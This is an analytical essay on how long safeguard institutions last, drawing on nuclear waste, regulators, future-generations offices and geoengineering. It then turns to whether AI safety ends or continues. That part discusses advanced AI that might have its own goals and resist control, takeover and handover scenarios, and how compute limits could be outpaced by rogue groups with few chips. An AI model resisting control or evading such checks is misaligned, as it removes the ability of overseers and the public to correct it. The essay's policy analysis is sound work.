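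An institution needs the authority to spend the money set aside for its work. From 1983, American nuclear power companies paid a tenth of a cent per kilowatt-hour into a fund for disposing of their spent fuel. The fund now holds more than $40 billion, but Congress must approve the spending, and Congress stopped funding the planned repository at Yucca Mountain after 2010. A court then made the government stop collecting the fee because there was no longer a project to fund.

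#### Passing on know-how

Inspectors and engineers know many things they have never written down. People learn such tacit knowledge through practice and personal instruction, as they learn to ride a bicycle. MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995), in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, argue that it matters even for nuclear weapons, because if designers retired without training successors, a country that wanted the weapons again would partly have to reinvent them.

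MacKenzie and Spinardi's historical evidence is that the atomic bomb was hard to copy. The spy Klaus Fuchs gave the Soviet Union a detailed description of the first American bomb in June 1945. The Soviet programme had excellent physicists and Stalin's full support, but it still took four years, slightly longer than the American programme. Much of that time went into producing the plutonium. Britain also took longer than the Americans, although several of its scientists had worked on the American bomb. American designers interviewed by MacKenzie and Spinardi insisted that computer programs of up to a million lines could not replace human judgement. Only a few dozen fully experienced designers remained in the United States.

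Mackenzie and Spinardi state the limits of this claim in *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*, a newspaper article from the same year. Textbook physics will not disappear, and people willing to take short cuts might build a crude device fairly quickly. The loss of skill would make rebuilding slower and more visible, which helps with the third test of a closed problem but does not satisfy it. *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament* (Ritchie, 2023) includes this loss of skill among the ways to make disarmament hard to reverse.

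The same loss of knowledge threatens an institution that manages a danger. Around 2000, the United States set out to renew the W76 warhead, which contains a secret material known as Fogbank. The plant that made Fogbank had closed, most of the staff had left, and few records survived. The first batches from a new plant did not work. Engineers eventually discovered that modern cleaning removed an essential impurity from the original ingredients. The original makers could not have recorded the impurity's role because they did not know about it.

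The usual way to preserve skills is to keep people practising, even when there is nothing new to build. Gusterson (2005) describes American weapons laboratories training new scientists to maintain weapons they cannot test. He notes that even replacing the epoxy in an ageing weapon can make designers doubt whether it will still work. Practising on simulations preserves some skills, but if a simulation is wrong, a generation of scientists can learn the same error.

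#### Resisting capture

Regulators depend on companies for information and often for future jobs, and may come to treat the companies' interests as their own. One defence is to separate the people who study failures from those who write the rules. McCray and colleagues found this separation in all five cases they studied. American air accident investigators became independent of the transport department in 1975, after cargo doors on some DC-10 airliners failed in flight and critics charged that officials had resisted the investigators' advice.

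Capture is especially likely when a regulator also earns money from the industry. The Minerals Management Service collected billions of dollars a year from offshore oil and gas for the US government and also policed the safety of the rigs. Official investigators found that some staff had accepted gifts from the companies. In April 2010 the Deepwater Horizon rig exploded in the Gulf of Mexico, killing 11 workers and causing a huge oil spill. The government then split the agency so that the people who inspected the rigs no longer collected the money.

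#### Keeping consent

People accept a long burden more readily if they had a real chance to refuse it. Finnish law gives a municipality a veto over a nuclear waste repository on its land. In 2000, the council of Eurajoki voted 20 to 7 to accept the Onkalo repository. In Germany, politicians chose the salt dome at Gorleben in 1977 without local consent. Protests continued for decades, and in 2020 Germany excluded Gorleben from its national site search on geological grounds.

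Public consent also has to last beyond the lifetimes of the people who gave it. Few of the Finns who voted in 2000 will be alive when workers close the tunnels in the 2120s. Sardo and colleagues summarise a comparison of ten European countries that found a broad move towards public participation and more flexible decisions on nuclear waste. These changes give later residents some say, though they can hardly refuse waste that is already underground.

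#### Losing a key member

An institution can prepare for a member's departure by drawing its money, staff and equipment from many sources, so that no single member is indispensable. In 2011 the United States stopped paying its dues to UNESCO, the UN's cultural and scientific organisation, after UNESCO admitted Palestine. UNESCO lost 22 per cent of its regular budget and had to freeze hiring and cut programmes. It then found other donors. When the United States announced in 2025 that it would leave at the end of 2026, its payments made up about 8 per cent of UNESCO's total budget.

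An institution can replace a departing member's money more easily than its promise. Canada withdrew from the Kyoto Protocol, an agreement to limit greenhouse gases, a year before the first period of commitments ended in 2012. Its emissions were far above its limit, and leaving spared it from buying emission permits that its government expected to cost about 14 billion Canadian dollars. Members are most tempted to withdraw when keeping a promise has become expensive, which may also be when the other members most need them to keep it.

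### Speaking for people who cannot vote

Some parliaments have created offices to defend the interests of future generations. In 2001 Israel's Knesset set up a commission under a retired judge, Shlomo Shoham. He could demand information from public bodies and comment on bills in a dozen fields. Legislators had to give him time to comment, so he could in effect delay a bill. Members complained about the cost and about interference in their work. When his term ended in 2006 they appointed no successor, and in 2010 they abolished the post.

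Hungary's parliament elected Sándor Fülöp as ombudsman for future generations in 2008. He investigated environmental complaints, could tell a company to stop causing damage, and could go to court if it refused. A new constitution that took effect in 2012 combined Hungary's separate ombudsmen into one office. The advocate for future generations became a deputy with fewer independent powers, and Fülöp resigned that year.

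The Welsh commissioner has lasted longer with weaker powers. A 2015 law requires Welsh public bodies to consider the long-term effects of their decisions. The commissioner advises these bodies and can review their conduct. After a review, a body must follow the commissioner's recommendations or publish its reasons for refusing, but the commissioner cannot overrule it. In 2019 a High Court judge refused to let campaigners use the law against a school closure, describing its duties as vague and aspirational. The same year the Welsh government cancelled a motorway that the first commissioner, Sophie Howe, had criticised. The first minister cited both cost and environmental damage, so her influence on the decision is unclear.

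Two reviews in 2025 reached mixed conclusions. The Auditor General for Wales found that the law was making a difference but had not produced the system-wide change it was meant to bring. The current commissioner, Derek Walker, asked the government to protect spending on prevention, which is easy to cut when money is short.

A legislature that creates an office by ordinary vote can usually abolish it the same way, and its members have more reason to do so if the office obstructs them. Three cases are too few to establish that such offices survive only if they can't stop anything, and Hungary's government was reorganising all its ombudsmen, not only this one. None of the three offices was designed to inspect a technology. An office like these could at most argue for the inspectorate when the inspectorate's budget came up for a vote.

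### Binding people who never agreed

Rules that are hard to change protect a long-term task from short-term politics, but they also become outdated and bind people who had no say in them. Düvel and Schmidt regard this as an inherent conflict in democracies, because lawmakers represent current voters while much of the harm falls on people who cannot vote yet.

Thomas Jefferson proposed in 1789 that every law should expire after 19 years, by which time, he calculated, about half the adults alive when it passed would have died. James Madison replied that some acts of one generation benefit the next, so it is fair to ask the next generation to help pay for them. He also argued that regular expiry would leave people unsure which laws would still hold.

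Making safeguards harder to repeal protects the useful ones but also keeps mistaken ones in place longer. Suppose a new parliament takes office every four years and each has a 20 per cent chance of wanting to scrap a useful safeguard. If one vote is enough to repeal it, the safeguard has a 0.4 per cent chance of surviving the 25 parliaments of a century. Sweden changes its constitution only if two successive parliaments agree, and under that rule the chance rises to 43 per cent. Now suppose the safeguard is a mistake and each parliament has an even chance of recognising this. Removing it would take an average of 8 years if one vote is enough and 24 years if two are needed. This model treats parliaments as independent, but real ones often share members and opinions, so requiring two votes probably gives less protection than calculated here.

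A rule that leaves no room for judgement is hard for lobbyists to weaken, but it is equally hard to correct when the science improves. The Delaney Clause, added to American food law in 1958, bans any food additive that causes cancer in people or animals, at any dose. Chemists could then detect only fairly large traces, but later instruments could find a few parts in a billion, so the clause began to apply to risks too small to matter. Congress exempted pesticide residues in 1996. In January 2025 regulators still had to ban the dye Red No. 3 because it caused cancer in male rats, even though they said this happens through a process that does not occur in humans.

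McCray and colleagues add that permanent rules discourage research, because few people will pay to study a question the law has settled. Firms may still prefer a mediocre rule that stays the same to a better one that keeps changing, because they have to plan investments around the rules.

Lawmakers can reduce the conflict by making the duty to oversee a technology harder to change than the limits placed on it. A constitution could require the government to inspect the technology, fund the inspectors and review the limits every ten years, while leaving ordinary officials to set the limits. Later generations could still tighten or loosen the limits, but would find it harder to end the inspections and reviews.

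Düvel and Schmidt partly answer the objection about consent. They argue that a democracy has a duty to govern for the long term when a problem threatens the basic rights of people who cannot yet vote, feasible and proportionate measures exist, and those measures need coordinated effort over a long time. This duty justifies some limits on what present voters may do, but only when all three conditions hold. It does not justify measures that would make later voters' lives much worse, because those would not be proportionate.

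### A test case: solar geoengineering

Solar geoengineering would cool the Earth by reflecting a little sunlight back into space. In the most studied method, aircraft would release sulphur dioxide about 20 km up, where it forms a haze of tiny droplets. The eruption of Mount Pinatubo in 1991 produced a similar haze and cooled the world by about half a degree for a year or so. The droplets fall out within a year or two, so operators would have to keep replacing them.

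The haze doesn't remove carbon dioxide, so the programme has to run until people have removed enough by other means. The UN climate panel's best estimate is that every 1,000 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide emitted warms the world by about 0.45 °C. If the programme hid half a degree of warming, people would have to remove about 1,100 billion tonnes before they could end it without that warming returning. At 10 billion tonnes a year, this would take about 110 years after net emissions from all other sources had reached zero. That rate is a quarter of today's emissions and far more than machines remove now.

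#### How likely is termination shock?

If operators suddenly stopped solar geoengineering, most of the warming it had masked would return within a decade or two, an effect scientists call termination shock. Christopher Trisos and colleagues (2018) modelled a sudden stop after fifty years of use. They found that climate zones would typically move more than 10 km a year, too fast for many plants and animals to keep up. In the regions richest in wildlife, the zones would move more than twice as fast as under recent or projected climate change.

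Andy Parker and Peter Irvine replied to such fears the same year, in *The Risk of Termination Shock From Solar Geoengineering*. They accepted that a shock could be severe but argued that it was less likely than people often assumed. A programme that offset only a tenth of a degree of warming could end overnight without much harm, because the world now warms by that much in about four years. If a larger programme stopped, there would be some months to restart it because the existing haze would linger. Many countries could afford the aircraft, and all of them would have a strong motive to prevent a shock. Operators could also keep spare equipment in several places.

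Aaron Tang and Luke Kemp (2021) objected that this gives too little weight to disasters large enough to stop every operator at once. A nuclear war or a severe pandemic could end the flights, and the survivors would then face rapid warming as well. Seth Baum and colleagues described this double catastrophe in 2013.

These arguments mostly concern different kinds of failure. If a single operator has a 1 per cent chance each year of stopping for good, the chance that the programme lasts 110 years is 33 per cent. If other countries take over in time in 19 cases out of 20, that chance rises to 95 per cent, which supports Parker and Irvine. Adding a 0.1 per cent yearly chance of a catastrophe that stops everybody reduces it to 85 per cent. Spare aircraft would hardly change that figure, because most of the remaining risk comes from the catastrophe. Any estimate of the programme's danger therefore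 depends heavily on the assumed chance of a global collapse, and nobody has a reliable figure for that.

#### The seven requirements applied

| Requirement | What would help | What would be difficult |
|---|---|---|
| Detecting breaches | Satellites can see a large haze | Nobody could easily prove that it caused a particular drought |
| Revising the rules | Operators could change the dose within a year or two | Regional effects may take decades to separate from ordinary weather |
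| Secure money | The cooling is cheap | Payments must continue through wars and recessions |
| Know-how | Crews would practise constantly | Several countries would need trained crews |
| Resisting capture | Public agencies could run the flights | Suppliers and fossil fuel producers could profit from a longer programme |
| Keeping consent | Many countries might welcome less heat | Countries may want different temperatures, and later generations could not safely refuse |
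| Losing a member | Other countries could take over | A war among the operators could stop them all |

Money would be the smallest of these problems. Wake Smith (2020) estimated that each degree of cooling would cost about $18 billion a year. Commercial capture is already a practical concern, because Stardust, a company that hopes to supply governments with its own reflective particle, raised $60 million in 2025.

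Consent looks like the hardest requirement to meet, because a generation that inherited a large solar geoengineering programme could phase it out slowly only if it accepted the warming or removed the carbon first. Frank Biermann and colleagues argued in 2022 that no existing institution could govern the technology fairly, and proposed an international agreement not to use it. Such an agreement would also need continuing management to detect and deter any country that went ahead alone.

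Rabitz's three conditions suggest that governments will be slow to agree on either course. Countries differ over how much cooling they want, if any, and existing treaties do not settle whether solar geoengineering is pollution or protection against climate change. *A preliminary framework for understanding the governance of novel environmental technologies* explains that existing rules imply no default answer when a technology may both create and reduce environmental risks. Rabitz treats the lack of a response from the UN climate convention as an example of drift. Switzerland and other countries proposed resolutions at the UN Environment Assembly in 2019 and 2024 but withdrew them both times for lack of agreement.

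If some countries went ahead anyway, they could limit the danger by keeping the cooling small until they had institutions with a proven record of maintaining it. Suddenly losing a tenth of a degree of cooling would be a setback. If they let the programme grow to a full degree before then, they would depend on unproven institutions working without a long break for more than two centuries, assuming the same rate of carbon removal.

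## Is the safety of advanced AI a task of decades or one without end?

A large solar geoengineering programme could end safely once people had removed enough carbon dioxide. People who work on the safety of advanced AI disagree about whether their task has a similar end point. Some expect a dangerous period of a few years or decades, after which machines far more capable than people will change every problem that remains. Others expect the work to last as long as the technology does.

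### Casper's argument

In 2022, Stephen Casper listed five requirements for a permanent solution. In March 2025, he published *Reframing AI Safety as a Neverending Institutional Challenge*, which begins with a question AI safety researchers constantly ask each other, "What are your timelines?" The question implies that there will be a critical moment when humanity either secures a good future or loses it. Casper thinks transformative technologies have instead usually tested societies through a long series of developments.

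Casper considers a future in which AI has transformed the world and humanity has survived. Either one coalition then controls the technology everywhere, or the technology spreads. Casper thinks it will probably spread, because power is embedded in many global structures that resist overthrow, and a country able to dominate the world may not do so. In the late 1940s only the United States had nuclear weapons, and it did not take over the world. Other transformative technologies have spread, and so far AI has too.

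Casper argues that technical alignment can't be enough if AI spreads. Making AI systems serve their operators' goals ensures safety only if the combined effects of many such systems cause no catastrophe, and if everyone who controls a powerful system is benevolent and responsible. Once many groups have the technology, some will almost certainly be malicious or reckless, and an aligned system would serve them too. Casper compares this with nuclear technology, which reliably makes electricity or destroys cities when its users want it to, so the danger of nuclear war remains because of institutions rather than engineering.

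He adds that better alignment can increase some dangers by speeding up AI development and making misuse more effective. He would rather see AI safety researchers help governments build expertise, make developers more transparent and accountable, and prepare for disasters.

Casper's choice between monopoly and spread leaves out a middle case, in which a few groups have the technology and keep it from everyone else. Nuclear weapons, for example, have spread to only nine countries in eighty years. But this case still supports his conclusion. Suppose each group with powerful AI has a 0.1 per cent chance a year of causing a catastrophe, independently of the others. The chance of avoiding a catastrophe for a century is then 90 per cent with one group, 41 per cent with nine, and about 1 in 22,000 with a hundred. Keeping the number of groups small would greatly reduce the risk, but it would require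 continuing effort.

### Is alignment still necessary?

Steven Byrnes, who works mainly on technical alignment, replied to Casper's essay on the forum LessWrong. He denied that alignment researchers generally think their work is sufficient, and pointed out that many of them also write about governance and competition between developers. He argued that alignment is still necessary, because without it people would eventually learn to build powerful systems that don't care whether humans live or die. Running these systems would be very profitable, so more and more people would do it.

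Byrnes thinks avoiding extinction requires either never building superintelligent AI, or both inventing adequate safety practices and ensuring that developers follow them. He thinks all three are hard. He compares the work to biosafety. Some laboratories study dangerous viruses with inadequate precautions, but inventing better ones is still worthwhile. One group can improve the equipment while another presses laboratories to use it.

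Casper replied that he had never opposed alignment solutions, only the share of attention that leading companies and their allies give them. He also said that people are, more likely than not, already good enough at alignment. Byrnes called this a coherent position but strongly disagreed, because he expects future AI to differ from today's in ways that make alignment much harder. He thought Casper should have written two essays, one claiming that alignment is easy and one claiming that institutions are unprepared, and he would have agreed with the second.

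The nuclear comparison is weakest on this point. Another reader objected that a warhead has no goals of its own and can't resist the people who control it, while the field of alignment began with the worry that an advanced AI system might have its own goals and resist control. Casper's case for lasting institutions holds even if alignment is hard. The institutions would then have more to do, because they would also have to make careless developers adopt the solution once somebody finds it.

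### "A few decades at most"

Another reader accepted that there would be many social problems but argued that humans would face them for "a few decades at most". In this reader's view, anyone who can control or align AI systems far more competent than people will no longer face today's institutional problems, because greater intelligence can solve most failures of coordination. The reader also argued that humanity will hand over control to a successor, such as AI systems, people with enhanced intelligence, or a civilisation that relies heavily on AI. Whether that successor shares human preferences is, on this account, partly a technical question that people can settle only before the handover.

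Casper answered that they disagreed about whether a small regime would take control from normal human institutions. He thought this unlikely and warned that people could use the idea to justify harmful actions. The reader replied that no small regime was necessary. The internet and the spread of democracy had already forced governments to change how they work, and much more capable machines would force larger changes. Some institutional problems would remain, but people alive today would have little influence over them.

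The claim about intelligence is too strong, because people often fail to cooperate for reasons other than a lack of intelligence. Two brilliant negotiators can still want the same territory, and each can gain by breaking a promise the other cannot check. AI may make promises easier to check, as Christiano hoped, but it could also help people cheat.

Even if the handover happens, it ends only the human part of the task. The danger would be limited to the reader's "few decades" only if the successor kept the yearly risk close to zero afterward.

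A few decades may also be too short to make advanced AI safe. In *Wei Dai's Shortform*, Dai writes that some risks other than an AI takeover probably can't be reduced to an acceptable level without a long pause, perhaps of several decades. Treating AI systems well may require an understanding of consciousness, which philosophers have sought for centuries. Protecting people from manipulation by AI may require progress in understanding how philosophy itself works. The economics of advanced AI may also favour concentrated power so strongly that no good solution exists, in which case more time would not produce a permanent one.

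### Resilience

In *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor compare AI with electricity and the internet, which transformed society but remained tools under human control. They think AI can become much more advanced than it was in 2025 and still fit this description, and they expect neither a handover nor a critical moment.

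Their main reason is that technologies change society slowly, even when technical progress is fast. Somebody has to invent a method, turn it into a product and persuade people to use it, and organisations then have to reorganise their work around it. Factories gained little from electric motors for nearly forty years after Edison opened his first central power station, until owners redesigned their buildings around production lines. A study in August 2024 found that 40 per cent of American adults used generative AI, but for only 0.5 to 3.5 per cent of all working hours. People use AI more now, but the difference between trying a tool and relying on it remains important.

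They expect dangerous uses to spread even more slowly, because mistakes do serious harm and regulators intervene. They cite a tool for predicting sepsis that looked accurate in its developer's tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. It relied partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, information that would come too late for a real warning system.

Narayanan and Kapoor therefore recommend resilience as the main protection against catastrophe. A resilient society can limit the harm from a failure and recover from it. For example, after automated trading contributed to a sudden stock market crash in 2010, regulators added limits that halt trading when prices move too fast. Narayanan and Kapoor also want governments to reduce uncertainty about what AI is doing. They argue that if AI turns out to be a normal technology, drastic measures designed for an uncontrollable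 superintelligence would make matters much worse by aggravating ordinary problems such as inequality.

Resilience is a form of continuing management, because defenders must keep up with attackers and each new use needs its own rules. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore expect the work to last as long as Casper does, but they expect to have more time to do it. Their case depends on harm coming mainly from using AI rather than developing it. If a system could do serious damage while its makers were still testing it, slow adoption by hospitals and factories would offer little protection. Resilience also can't help after a catastrophe that leaves no survivors to recover.

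### Brakes

In the tenth essay of his series *How do we solve the alignment problem?* (2026), Joe Carlsmith argues that it should be possible to slow or stop AI development if safety requires it. Carlsmith is a philosopher who works at Anthropic, but the essay gives only his own views. Safety research takes time, and developers fail if they don't have enough time at each stage to make the next one safe. He writes that someone who admits this could happen but rejects any restraint is in effect planning to die in that case.

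Carlsmith estimates the harm of delay by assuming that safe superintelligence would remove other dangers. If those dangers carry a 0.1 per cent chance of existential catastrophe each year, a year's delay is worthwhile whenever it lowers the risk from AI by more than 0.1 percentage points. A person who cared only about people alive today would require a larger reduction, about 0.75 points, because roughly that share of them die each year. Carlsmith thinks research could easily achieve these reductions for several years, though perhaps not for decades.

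He also argues that rivals may find it easier to hold back together than the usual comparison with an arms race suggests. In his example, the risk of extinction is 50 per cent if your country builds superintelligence first, 60 per cent if its rival does, and 10 per cent if both wait. If the rival is racing, your country has a reason to race too. But if the rival waits, racing would add 40 percentage points of risk, so waiting is probably better. The two countries can therefore settle into either racing or waiting, depending on what each expects of the other. Joint restraint would end if one of them elected a leader who thought the danger was imaginary.

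Carlsmith prefers rules that apply again at each new level of capability over a single pause, which he doesn't expect to solve the problem. These rules would include a way to approve the next step when developers meet the standard. Within one country, a regulator could read a company's confidential evidence and keep it from competitors, as aviation regulators do. Internationally, the United States and China would probably each suspect that the other's inspectors might pass on secrets. Under an international restraint agreement, approving new systems may therefore be harder than banning them.

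### How long a limit on computing would last

Most designs for international brakes on AI development limit the computation that developers use to train models. Training adjusts a model's internal numbers using large amounts of data, and researchers measure the computation involved by counting arithmetic operations. Computation is easier to control than ideas because training a leading model takes thousands of expensive chips, whose supply depends on a few companies.

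The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which believes superintelligence built with current methods would cause human extinction, has published a detailed draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). It proposes a coalition, led by the United States and China, that would ban training that uses more than 10²⁴ operations and monitor training above 10²². The ban would cover training on the scale of some models already released, such as DeepSeek-R1, which took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations. Outside monitored buildings, nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025.

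A fixed limit becomes weaker as researchers find ways to train equally capable models with less computation. If the computation needed for a given capability falls by a factor of k each year, then

computation needed after t years = computation needed today / kᵗ

Suppose a capability takes 10²⁶ operations today, about as many as 25,000 H100 chips could do in three months at half speed. If the requirement falls threefold a year, the same capability will take about 1.7 × 10²¹ operations in ten years. One chip could do that in 40 days. If the requirement falls sixfold a year, the capability will take about 1.7 × 10¹⁸ operations, which one chip could do in less than an hour.

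Estimates of k vary widely. Carlsmith cites Ho and colleagues (2024), who found that the computation needed by language models halved about every 8 months (95 per cent range 5 to 14 months), a 2.8-fold fall each year (range 1.8 to 5.3). OpenAI researchers estimated about 1.7 for image recognition in 2020, and Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, guessed about 4 in January 2025. The last column of the table gives the time until 16 chips, the number allowed outside monitoring in the MIRI draft, could do the training within a year.

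| Yearly fall in computation needed | Operations needed in ten years | Years until 16 chips are enough |
|---|---|---|
| 1.8-fold | 2.6 × 10²³ | 10 |
| 2.8-fold | 3.1 × 10²¹ | 5.8 |
| 3-fold | 1.7 × 10²¹ | 5.4 |
| 5.3-fold | 6 × 10¹⁸ | 3.6 |
| 6-fold | 1.7 × 10¹⁸ | 3.3 |

The ten-year figures are very uncertain. The two ends of Ho and colleagues' range differ by a factor of about 44,000 after a decade, and the rate may change. Hans Gundlach and colleagues argued in 2025 that most of the past gain came from switching to a design called the transformer, whose advantage grows with the amount of computation. They concluded that small models had improved much more slowly. If so, a secret project with few chips would benefit less than the formula implies.

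There may also be a limit to how far the computation can fall. With ordinary methods, 1.7 × 10¹⁸ operations are enough to train a model about the size of the smallest version of GPT-2, released in 2019, on about three billion word fragments. It is hard to see how such a small model could store all the knowledge in today's leading models.

The controls would also change the rate. Researchers with fewer chips could run fewer experiments, which should slow progress, but AI systems that do research could speed it up. Carlsmith calculates that at Ho and colleagues' central rate, if the leading developer paused, a rogue group with a tenth of its computation would catch up in a little over two years, and a group with a hundredth in about four and a half. He concludes that a large coalition could probably prevent the most dangerous AI for at least a few years, but doubts it could do so for decades.

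To keep up with a threefold yearly fall, the coalition would have to lower its limit of 10²⁴ operations to about 1.7 × 10¹⁹ after ten years. One H100 could do that much in less than ten hours, so inspecting data centres would no longer be enough. Scher and colleagues expect this problem, so their draft also restricts research into better training methods and would check on researchers through interviews and whistleblowers. But a few researchers with a whiteboard are much harder to find than a data centre that uses as much power as a city. Carlsmith warns that the surveillance needed to confidently rule out such research would itself be frightening.

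### How a halt would end

Scher and colleagues say the halt they propose would last until developers can build superintelligence safely, "potentially decades". Their draft treaty has no end date, and a member could leave with 12 months' notice. Scher and colleagues accept that governments do not yet have the political will to sign it. They estimate that a pause by the United States alone would gain only about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up. A pause by both countries, without enforcement elsewhere, would probably gain a couple of years before another country caught up.

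A public statement from late 2025 calls for a ban on superintelligence until there is "broad scientific consensus" that developers can proceed safely, along with strong public support. This stopping rule is hard to apply because somebody has to decide whose agreement counts and how many dissenters would rule out a consensus.

In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Finke (2026) looked for better stopping rules in eight comparable cases, from the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 to the Paris climate agreement. None of these treaties specifies what would have to be true for everyone to agree that its purpose was complete. They mainly set out what happens when a member wants to leave early.

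Finke judges possible conditions for relaxing a halt by four standards: how accurately they track the real danger, how much freedom they leave to states, whether members can verify them, and whether they have worked before. A fixed end date is easy to verify, but it does not depend on whether AI has become safe. Developers could also prepare to race as soon as the halt ended. A council of experts could track the danger better, but governments might not accept its judgement, especially if they cared more about unemployment than extinction, or the reverse.

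A treaty could also have no exit clause. Under the international law of treaties, a member could then usually leave only with the consent of all members or after a fundamental change of circumstances. Finke thinks one likely change would be a country outside the treaty gaining a realistic chance to develop more advanced AI than the treaty's members.

Finke recommends a treaty that combines several of these ideas. It would begin with a fixed period, during which a new organisation would work out when further development could safely resume. Members could leave in extraordinary circumstances with four months' notice. He chose four months because the fastest construction of a leading AI data centre so far took about that long, and members need time to respond if an outsider starts building one.

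A short notice period for withdrawal protects members from outsiders but gives them less time to respond when another member leaves. If China left, the United States would have only four months to persuade it to return, rather than the 12 in the MIRI draft. Finke's shorter period would probably attract more signatures but would also make the treaty easier to abandon during a crisis.

### How long the first promises lasted

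Existing commitments on AI are much less demanding than an international halt, and several have already changed. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required companies to tell the government when they trained models with more than 10²⁶ operations. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

Anthropic pledged in September 2023 to pause development if it did not have adequate safeguards. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reports that the company dropped the pledge in February 2026. Under the new policy, Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. Carlsmith's example follows the same logic, since holding back makes sense there only while rivals do the same. The commitment to pause is therefore weakest when competition is closest, which may also be when a pause would matter most.

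The European Union's AI Act is binding law, but governments have postponed part of it. The Act entered into force in August 2024. Its duties for high-risk uses, such as screening job applicants, were due to apply from August 2026, and those for AI built into regulated products from August 2027. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amendment moved these dates to December 2027 and August 2028. The amendment took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the first deadline. One reason for the delay was that technical standards companies needed in order to comply were late. Until the duties apply, nobody can know how well they work.

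On 29 September 2026, Trump and six technology companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, signed a White House accord on AI. According to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026), each company is to have internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The accord is voluntary, and no court can enforce it. Even the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which has inspectors, failed to stop North Korea from building nuclear weapons.

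These cases are too few and too recent to show how long AI rules will generally last, and changing a rule is not always a failure. A threshold for computing operations written into law in 2023 should change as training methods improve. California's 2025 law on advanced AI also uses 10²⁶ operations, but it makes a modest provision for change by requiring a state department to advise every year on whether the definition needs updating. The changes to Anthropic's pledge and Biden's order, by contrast, removed commitments without replacing them with equally strong ones.

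### An extra year or two

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Amodei called for outside evaluators inside AI companies, industry coordination on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. He has asked for "an extra year or two", which is 1 or 2 per cent of a century.

Whether preparing for the arrival of superintelligence is enough depends on what happens afterwards. Suppose the arrival carries a 10 per cent risk of catastrophe, and two more years of preparation would cut this to 5 per cent. If no danger followed, the extra time would halve the total risk. But if the world then faced a yearly risk of 0.1 per cent, the extra time would cut the total over a century only from about 19 to 14 per cent. Roughly two-thirds of the remaining risk would come after the arrival.

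The two extra years would still be worth having, but in the second case they couldn't all go to alignment research. Governments would also need that time to hire and train inspectors, arrange steady funding for them and decide who could overrule them, because the inspectors' work would continue after the two years ended.
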